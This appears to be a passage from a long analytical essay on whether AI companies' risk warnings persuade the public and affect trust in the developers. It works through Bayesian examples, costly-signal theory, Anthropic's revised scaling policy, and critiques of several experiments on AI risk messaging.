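After AI company leaders called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Alexander (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all these theories are clearly false. He points out that experts with no company to promote are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Fortune's *Anthropic* page reported that Yoshua Bengio, an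 AI pioneer who works at a university, called for urgent international cooperation in response to Mythos.

Alexander also looks at what the executives believed before they had anything to sell. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he was a safety researcher at OpenAI and publicly worried about an arms race between AI developers.

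The survey makes the danger more believable but reveals little about the companies' motives, because a company can exploit a real danger. The 2013 discussion does concern motive, since Amodei can't have invented his fears to promote a product that did not exist. However, his early record does not explain why a company with a sales department publicises a particular danger on the day it launches a product.

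The early record has another weakness as evidence about the danger. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are more likely than others to start AI companies, so it isn't surprising that the founders believe it, and they may be honest but wrong.

Some people who advise companies on communication are less certain than Alexander. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told other communications professionals that the warnings were part fundraising and part justification for the companies' existence, with some ego mixed in. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives describe the warnings as an expression of genuine concern. Neither man can observe an executive's motives directly, so a listener still needs a way to weigh these explanations.

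### How one warning can raise belief and lower trust

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a new model poses a serious danger, and a 0.5 probability that the company making it is candid. She treats these as independent. If the company isn't candid, she assumes it is promotional, meaning it says whatever helps sales.

A candid company warns with probability 0.8 if there is danger and 0.1 if there is none. The listener thinks that danger sells, so she expects a promotional company to warn with probability 0.6 either way. Before she knows whether there is danger, the chance that a candid company will warn is

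0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

Now the company issues a warning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new belief in its candour:

(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.19 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.39.

For danger, she needs the chance of a warning if the danger is real. That is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so her new belief in the danger is

(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.57.

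The warning has made the listener more worried about the model and more suspicious of the company. She is more worried because the company may be candid, and candid companies warn mostly when there is something to fear. She is more suspicious because a company promoting its product is more likely than a candid one to issue a warning.

Suppose instead that warnings reduce sales, so a promotional company warns with probability only 0.1. The same warning from the same company now raises both beliefs. The table also shows what the listener should conclude if the company stays silent.

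| Chance that a promotional company warns | Danger after a warning (0.40 before) | Candour after a warning (0.50 before) | Danger after silence | Candour after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The general condition is easiest to see in the form of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

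odds of candour after the warning = odds before × (chance that a candid company warns ÷ chance that a promotional company warns).

A warning raises trust only if candid companies are more likely to give it than promotional ones. This is true no matter how frightening, detailed or accurate the warning is.

The condition also implies that reasonable listeners can draw opposite conclusions about a company from the same warning. If danger sells, as in the first row, the chance that a candid company warns is 0.1 + 0.7 × the listener's prior belief in danger. This exceeds 0.6 only if that belief is above about 0.71. After a warning, a listener who already thought serious danger 90% likely raises her belief in the company's candour from 0.50 to 0.55. For a listener who thought it only 10% likely, that belief falls from 0.50 to 0.22, because he did not expect a candid company to warn.

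Prior trust in turn affects how much the warning persuades a listener. If we still assume that claims of danger help sell the product, a listener who gives the company a 0.9 chance of being candid raises her belief in danger from 0.40 to 0.78, while one who gives it a 0.1 chance raises hers only to 0.43. The trust account predicts this difference, which follows here from ordinary reasoning about evidence, without appeal to loyalty or emotion.

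The numbers are invented, and people do not multiply probabilities while reading the news. The example also leaves out the kind of company that Serazio describes, which is both sincere and promotional. But it shows that the fact in dispute is whether warnings help to sell AI. Altman and Serazio think they do, and if they are right, a warning is poor evidence of candour even when it is true.

### Statements against interest

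Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people believe a speaker more when he seems to argue against his own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had participants read remarks about the powers of the courts. Some participants thought the speaker was a criminal, and others thought he was a prosecutor. In some versions he wanted stronger courts, and in others weaker ones.

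The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would obviously have suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so, when he argued for stronger ones. Participants were persuaded because they could find no selfish reason for his argument, not because they had come to admire him.

An AI company that asks for stricter AI regulation looks similar to a criminal who asks for stronger courts. But the criminal's argument would probably have lost its advantage if the participants had learned that the new powers would mainly put his rivals in prison. Sacks makes this kind of claim about Anthropic, and Altman makes a similar one about Mythos. Both dispute that the warning goes against the company's interest.

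Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, looked more closely at what listeners suspect. Their participants read a mayoral candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Beforehand, some learned that he had long held such views or that he was addressing environmentalists, so they expected him to favour the environment. Others learned that he had links to business or that he was speaking to business supporters, and expected the opposite. The speech changed more opinions when it contradicted expectations, and in that case participants also thought the speaker less biased.

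The experiment separated two biases that a listener might suspect in a speaker. *Reporting bias* is an unwillingness to say what he thinks, for example to please an audience. *Knowledge bias* is a distorted view of the facts, perhaps from a career spent among people who all agree. Sacks accuses Anthropic of reporting bias. A critic who accepts that Amodei has been sincerely worried since 2013 can still suspect him of knowledge bias.

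Evidence of sincerity removes only the first suspicion. Suppose our listener becomes certain that a company means what it says. The company may be well informed and warn as the candid company did, or it may be so used to thinking about disaster that it warns with probability 0.8 whether or not there is danger. If she thinks these equally likely, a warning raises her belief in danger from 0.40 to only 0.54. That is less than the 0.57 in the first version of the example, even though she no longer doubts the company's honesty.

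These experiments concerned individual speakers whose interests were easy to see, and the participants read short texts on matters they already understood. An AI company's interests are harder to work out. Its warnings may also become less persuasive as listeners come to expect them. The candidate was more persuasive when he said something unexpected, but by 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East, AI companies seemed to be reminding customers of the dangers with every new product.

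### Warnings that cost something

A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would find too burdensome to copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are able, and less able people find studying harder. Employers can then use degrees to identify able applicants, even if those applicants learned nothing useful, because less able people did not think a degree worth the effort. If everyone found the degree equally easy, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

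In the worked example, a cost has this effect when it reduces a promotional company's chance of warning from 0.6 to 0.1. Whether real warnings cost AI companies anything depends on who is listening, since the same warning may put off potential subscribers and attract investors. Only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll that Axios cites, and an opinion article in The Blaze lists AI developers' own talk of catastrophe among the reasons for public unease. Yet Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026. Nobody in this debate has measured any lost subscriptions or shown that the warnings brought in the investment.

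The costs are clearer for some individuals. Alexander recounts that when Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, also probably gave up millions. Someone who only wanted to promote AI would be unlikely to risk so much money. Serazio treats even Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, but he is describing its effect on the public, which Coxon doesn't control. The resignations are good evidence that both men were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right. They may also reduce a listener's trust in the companies the men left.

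Withholding Mythos looks costly too, because Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model widely. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, according to Quartz (2026), so in this respect it was paying rather than charging, contrary to Altman's joke about the price of a bomb shelter. But companies often give away a product to win customers, and credits cost a developer less than their face value if it charges more for computing than it pays. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Mythos might be extremely expensive to use. If it was too expensive for most customers, Anthropic lost little by holding it back. Outsiders would need the company's accounts to know how costly this signal was.

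### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had also made a promise that appeared to bind it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards its models would need as they became more dangerous. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained the pledge. Its board approved the change unanimously. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

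In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by paying for something now, such as moving troops to a border, or tie its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Withholding Mythos was a sunk cost because Anthropic gave up sales immediately. The pledge required almost no sacrifice in 2023 because no model was near the most dangerous levels, so it could show sincerity only if abandoning it later would seriously hurt Anthropic.

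Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an escape clause in a footnote to Anthropic's old policy. The clause first applied only in an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later widened it so that the company could relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. A company that used warnings as promotion could have made a pledge with that exception while giving up fairly little. But many people thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

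In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some felt deceived, and some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless.

How much the change should reduce trust in Anthropic depends on what a sincere company would have done. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could achieve the highest levels of security without government help. According to Williams and Freund, it also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

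A listener who finds this convincing might think that a sincere company would drop the pledge with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.9. If she started at 0.50, her belief in Anthropic's sincerity should fall only to 0.47. A second listener who starts at the same point and agrees about the insincere company, but gives a sincere one only a 0.2 chance of dropping the pledge, should fall to 0.18. Their conclusions differ because they disagree about whether competition excuses what Anthropic did.

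The way Anthropic handled this is also a reason to think better of its honesty, though it gives no reassurance about the danger. Anthropic announced an unwelcome change and gave its reasons, when it could have kept the popular pledge and quietly relied on the escape clause. That is closer to a statement against interest. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, but they came to prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow in practice.

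Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to install expensive safeguards or stop. This made such a declaration a more credible warning than an essay. But the requirement also gave Anthropic a reason not to make the declaration, as Williams and Freund note, and this made its silence less reassuring. In the second row of the table, silence lowers the listener's belief in danger from 0.40 to 0.29. If the requirement also discourages the candid company, so that it warns of a real danger only 40% of the time, silence lowers her belief only to 0.36.

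Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to set nonbinding public safety goals. The company can admit bad news more easily in these reports because an admission no longer obliges it to stop, but that also makes an admission a weaker signal. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and that the reaction will not be the same if Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable in a report while justifying a release. Anthropic also writes the reports itself, and outside review is required only in limited circumstances.

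In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). If it paused now, a listener could infer more about its sincerity than from an earlier pause, which it might have made only to keep an awkward promise. The clarification itself is almost no evidence of sincerity, since every AI developer is free to pause.

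## Experiments that give people information about AI risk

In theory, whether a warning makes people trust an AI company less depends on why they think companies warn. Several experiments since 2024 have tested how people react to news and warnings about AI, and most found that a short text made people more worried about AI. But none of the six best-documented studies measured participants' trust in AI developers after they had read the text, so these studies are much better evidence about belief in risk claims than about trust.

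### What a risk article does to opinion

One of the clearest tests appeared in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. The researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and gave everyone a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, and another read a 426-word article about its benefits. The two articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article described teaching tailored to each student, while the risks article said students might never learn to write properly. A control group of 1,330 people read only the definition before answering the questions.

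All answers were on seven-point scales. People who read the risk article rated AI's expected effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points worse than the control group did. They also moved 0.67 points towards the view that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, the same average change as if two in three readers had moved one point and the rest had not moved. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points.

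The benefits article had weaker effects. It changed ratings of the expected effects of AI by 0.40 points and ratings of the balance of benefits and risks by 0.24, and it did not reduce support for regulation. People may give more weight to bad news than to good, as Slovic found for nuclear power. But the risk article may also have been more convincing, and an experiment with one article of each kind can't rule that out.

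The study has a flaw that could have affected its results. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so impatient people stayed in that group but were removed from the others. The groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment published in *Science Communication*, found a much smaller difference with much shorter texts. Some participants read one sentence describing AI as social progress, and others read one describing it as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither sentence. The longer articles probably had more effect because they gave reasons and examples, although the public had also heard far more about AI by 2024. Each article made several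 claims, so the results don't show which ones changed people's minds.

### Whether extinction stories displace present harms

The mock article was mostly about familiar harms such as surveillance and lost jobs. Some critics object specifically to talk of extinction, arguing that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that the distraction suits technology companies. If they are right, a developer's warning about extinction could make people believe that claim and care less about other risks.

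*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's extinction risk, present harms or benefits, depending on the group. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

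The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The rise on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would still be likely to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

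Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second, where people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third experiment, the difference on the same question was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The third result deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and each participant rated every statement about present harms, rather than only one as in the second.

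Participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than extinction. Reading about extinction made it seem more likely, but it did not become their main worry.

The critics could still be right that talk of extinction distracts institutions. A reader can worry about two problems at once more easily than a small regulator can investigate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding or regulators' attention.

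### News about AI that contains no warning

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) asked 1,491 American adults from a nationally representative panel about trust in March and April 2024. A randomly chosen 744 read three short news excerpts about AI, which described the language model GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other 747 read excerpts about non-AI research on how babies learn language, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love.

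After each excerpt, participants rated the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided" from 1 to 5. Trust was lower for the AI excerpts in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

These figures do not show that learning about AI lowers trust in it, because nobody rated a technology without reading about it first. Suppose people would give companion chatbots 2.0 out of 5 before reading about them and 2.3 afterward, but would give research on brain chemistry 3.8 in either case. The experiment would find a large trust gap even though reading had increased trust in the chatbots. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that people tend to mistrust AI when they read about it, but they may have mistrusted it just as much before.

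The researchers originally planned to ask participants whether the text changed their trust. The registered statement was "Reading this makes me trust this innovation/advance" (Nikolova, 2024, *In AI We Trust?*). The new wording is probably better, because people are bad at judging how a text has affected them. But a question about people's present level of trust can show the effect of reading only if some participants read nothing.

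The excerpts also differed in ways other than whether they involved AI. Replika is a commercial product that someone might use in place of a partner, while the study of romantic love is a scientific finding that readers don't have to act on. A person could be wary of the first and comfortable with the second without having any view of AI. The two medical texts were more alike, since both described new ways of dealing with cancer, and that pair had by far the smallest gap.

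Nikolova and Angrisani's results suggest that ignorance is not the main reason people trust AI advances less than other advances. Participants rated their own awareness of AI or of science before reading an excerpt, and the trust gap did not depend on these ratings. How well people felt they understood the excerpt explained almost none of the gap in medicine and only a small part of it in the other two areas. However, three-quarters of the AI group put themselves in the two lowest categories of awareness, and only 49 people put themselves in the two highest. The study therefore provides little evidence about well-informed people, and it did not test whether participants judged their own knowledge accurately.

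Fear, excitement and expected benefit to society accounted for more of the gap, especially in medicine, where the researchers' four explanations together accounted for about 90% of it. The researchers treated these reactions as causes of trust. But participants answered all the questions about an excerpt together, so their general feeling about the excerpt could have produced every answer, as the associationist view holds.

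### The same people before and after

Another way to detect a change in opinion is to question people twice, as Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all in their experiment, they gave another 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. One of its warnings was that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The analysis covered the 97 who passed a test on what they had read.

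Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the question of whether AI is good or bad for society, so there is hardly any doubt that participants' views became more negative after reading. But even a small change can produce a large Bayes factor if it is consistent enough, because the factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change.

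The Doomsday readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. This evidence is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. If the second set drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The 718 people who read neutral articles about AI answered the same two sets of questions. Subtracting their average change from the Doomsday readers' average change would remove the problem, but the reported test used only the Doomsday group's answers.

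The packet was about catastrophe, but it did not clearly change people's views on whether humans will lose control of AI. Inconclusive results like this are common with only 97 people.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

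The 20-point rise in the median makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median rose by 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

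People new to the arguments changed their minds most. The table shows the average change by amount of earlier exposure, excluding one person who had heard nothing about the arguments.

| Earlier exposure | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
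| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what one would expect if the arguments themselves have an effect, since more of their content is new to newcomers. The four groups had started with similar estimates, so newcomers' larger shift can't be explained by their having more room to move. But 60% of 15 people is only nine, and the fall among experts came from two people. The researchers also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they couldn't have known much before.

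The result fits the knowledge account less well than it first appears to. On that account, newcomers should have moved towards AI researchers' views. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was a 5% probability, and the mean was 16.2%. The audience started far above both figures and moved further away. The wording explains part of the difference, because the Harvard question assumed that nobody would restrain the companies. The evening was also closer to a persuasive message than a neutral lesson, despite Kestin's counterarguments.

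Participants chose to attend the talk, which limits how far the result applies to other people. Before it began, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. People who spend an evening at a talk with such a title may be unusually open to its argument. In addition, 40 of the roughly 180 attendees completed the first survey but did not provide a matching second one. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average change among the rest would be too high.

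The lack of a control group would be a problem even if the audience had perfectly represented the public. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think he wants, even in an anonymous survey. Some may also have raised their estimates because they spent an hour thinking about the question. Surveying a second audience before and after a talk on an unrelated topic, such as black holes, would have shown how much estimates change without any argument about AI. It would also help if someone other than the speaker and the moderator repeated the study.

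Asking people to report their own change of mind is even less reliable. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. At Harvard, only a third of the audience raised their estimates after an hour. The participants and questions differed, but part of the gap is probably due to the method, since it is easy to tell a researcher that her material worked. *AI x risk in the news* describes how the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate these risks, avoided this problem by asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after they saw media items.

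Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts readings on AI safety and found a slight trend towards more concern, but the data were too weak to establish that the readings caused it. This result and the expert row in the Harvard table are both what we would expect if most experts had already encountered the arguments and made up their minds.

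### Belief and willingness to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which risk claims would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They write as advocates who think the public should mobilise over AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person made 15 choices, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

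Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

The method can't support such a strong conclusion. It ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last however persuasive it is. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would lead 25. The extinction message would lose most comparisons, just as it would if it persuaded nobody. Telling these two cases apart would require a control group that saw no message. The researchers also did not count real signatures.

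Three messages are also a small sample of what one can write about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better message about extinction might have improved that theme's score too.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for their result: reminders of death make people defensive, few people understand exponential growth intuitively, and nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. These reasons plausibly explain why someone might not act, but they are less convincing as explanations for rejecting the claim itself, because Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated a catastrophe as more possible after reading about one. A person can accept that AI might end humanity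 and still be more motivated to write to her senator by the threat to her daughter's first job.

Support for a policy may not require belief in catastrophe either. In the first round of message tests in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policy interventions whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Liberals found a message based on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is tentative evidence of the partisan division that the cultural explanation predicts, although the message was not written to test that explanation.

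### How long the effects last

None of the six main studies contacted participants again. The Doomsday readers answered their second survey in the same session as the first, and the Harvard audience answered theirs at the event. The results therefore reflect what people think when a text is fresh in their minds.

The closest evidence on how long such effects last comes from persuasion on other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader, and followed up with participants in September 2026. By then, the AI system's effect on opinion had shrunk to about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In one part of the study, professional fundraisers and an AI system asked people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable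 effect on a new decision to donate.

If the effect in the *Science Communication* article faded at the same rate, it would shrink from 0.67 points on the balance of risks and benefits to about 0.09. The reported results imply that chance alone typically shifts this kind of average by about 0.08 points in a study of that size, so a follow-up with the same participants would probably not have detected the effect.

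The comparison is rough. A conversation is more absorbing than an article, so an article's effect might fade faster. But the experiments gave people information only once, while someone who follows the news may hear a new warning every week, and repetition could maintain an effect that would otherwise fade. Hou and colleagues make a similar point about their own subject, where they found almost no immediate effect but could not rule out one that builds up over time. An experimenter could test this by sending participants a short news item every few days for two months, then waiting another month before asking the questions.

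### The missing question about developers

The table compares the six main studies.

| Study | Participants | What they read or heard | Comparison | Main result | Trust in developers measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science Communication* experiment | 3,165 in the US | Mock article on AI's risks or benefits | Definition of AI only | Risk article: 0.67 points towards "risks outweigh benefits" on a 7-point scale | No |
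| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and UK | Five headlines on extinction, present harms or benefits | No headlines | AI's capacity for catastrophe rated 0.25–0.28 points higher on a 5-point scale; no consistent fall in concern about present harms | No |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | 1,491 in the US | News of AI advances | News of other science | Trust in the advance lower by 0.23–1.22 standard deviations | No, only trust in the advance |
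| Hou and colleagues | 97 in the US | "Doomsday" packet | Same people before reading | Darker view of AI's effect on society; less confidence in safety testing | No, only responsibility for harm |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 at a Harvard event | Talk and discussion on extinction | Same people before the event | Mean risk estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | 18 short messages on six themes | The other messages | Jobs ranked highest, extinction lowest | Not in the message test |

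Some of these studies came close to measuring trust in developers. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, and the Doomsday packet did not appear to change the developer's rank. But responsibility differs from trust. A patient can hold her surgeon fully responsible for an operation because she trusts him to do it. The packet's effect on confidence in safety testing is more relevant, since developers rely on such tests when they claim that a model is safe. Even so, a reader who loses confidence in the tests because she decides that none can guarantee safety may think no worse of the people who run them.

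Participants in the *Science Communication* experiment said whether they thought science overcomes almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. The risk article moved answers 0.22 points towards the pessimistic end, while the benefits article made no detectable difference. The researchers call this trust in science, but the question measures people's judgement of the consequences of science, and an honest and careful company might well agree with the pessimists.

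Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Those figures come from a separate survey in five countries in June 2025, so they can't show whether any of the messages changed people's opinion of developers. Other research on warnings and trust has focused on the product. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), for example, showed some participants cards about the risks of using chatbots for health questions, and first explained to some groups how those risks arise. That design could separate the effect of an explanation from that of a warning, but the study measured trust in chatbots, not in their developers.

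Bullock and colleagues have already used two suitable questions. They asked people how much they trusted AI companies, on a scale from 1 to 7, and whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". Neither question mentions how dangerous AI is, so a participant can come to believe a warning without lowering her score. The second question is about motives, so it is especially useful for separating someone who thinks a company is dishonest from someone who thinks its task is hard.

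A study of ordinary size could measure the effect on trust. Suppose a text raises perceived risk by 0.4 of a standard deviation, and trust in companies falls in proportion to the correlation of −0.39 that Bullock and colleagues found. Trust would then fall by about 0.16 of a standard deviation. An experiment with roughly 610 people in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting this. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had 4,800 people in four groups, so adding one question about trust in companies would probably have been enough to detect such an effect or show that it was unlikely.

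An average change of zero would be harder to interpret, because opposite changes in different people could cancel out. To detect this, researchers would have to know beforehand how dangerous participants thought AI was. They could ask a few weeks earlier, in a survey on several subjects, so that participants would be less likely to remember their answers and try to be consistent with them. They would also have to tell participants who was speaking. The experiments with mock articles and headlines were not designed to vary the speaker.

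## Experiments on who gives the warning and how openly

If the trust account is right, a warning should be more convincing when it comes from someone the audience trusts. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same text and changing only the speaker. A company can also choose whether to describe its product's flaws in detail, mention them vaguely or leave them out, and each choice may affect its reputation and its sales.

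### The same news from a scientist or a journalist

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the source of information about AI and the environment in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read good news, for example that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read bad news, for example that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. About half of each group read that the information came from a scientist, and the rest that it came from a news article. A control group read nothing.

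Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. Bad news lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. Good news raised it by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The effect of the news was therefore almost the same whichever of them delivered it.

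Based on the reported standard errors, the two-point gap between the bad-news messengers has a margin of error of nearly eight points in either direction, so the effect of the messenger could still be up to about a third as large as the effect of the news. The messenger clearly mattered for only one of 14 outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. Comparing the messengers on every outcome, for good and bad news separately, makes 28 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two such results.

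This result fits poorly with the trust account. Before reading anything, participants in the control group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and their trust in the news media at 47, so the scientist should have been more persuasive, but was not. Reading any of the texts also made people feel four to five points less informed about AI and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who feel they know little should rely most on the source.

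But the experiment was a weak test of the trust account. The two versions differed by only a few words, and the news article reported the same precise figures, so readers may have trusted it because of the research behind them. Neither speaker had a commercial interest in the message. A better test would check whether people who trust scientists responded more to the scientist than other people did. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan to do this but left it for future work. They also asked about trust only before the message, so their results can't show how giving bad news affects a speaker's reputation.

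Trust may depend on who discloses a weakness. Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* summarises a 2022 study by Ratcliff and Wicke of how audiences react to uncertainty in science. People saw researchers who disclosed the uncertainty in their own work as more objective, but trusted the work less when outside scientists pointed it out. By analogy, an AI developer might lose less trust over a flaw it reports itself than over one an outside tester reveals. The analogy is loose, since academics usually have less money at stake in a finding than a company has in a product.

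### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to hear a risk claim from an AI company, its chief executive, a departing employee or an independent scientist, and then measured their trust in that speaker. That would be the most direct test of whether warning the public makes people trust AI developers more or less. Without it, we don't know whether people find a warning from Amodei less believable than the same warning from Bengio, or whether Amodei loses their trust by giving it.

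A simple experiment could tell all participants that a new AI model can find serious flaws in banking software, but name a different speaker in each version. Participants would then judge how likely the harm is and separately rate the speaker's competence, honesty and concern for the public. They should also rate AI developers in general, because a warning from a departing employee might lead people to trust her more and the company she left less.

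However, the study would have to be large. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 in each group. In experiments on other subjects, openness has often changed trust in the source by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

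### What people want from an AI company

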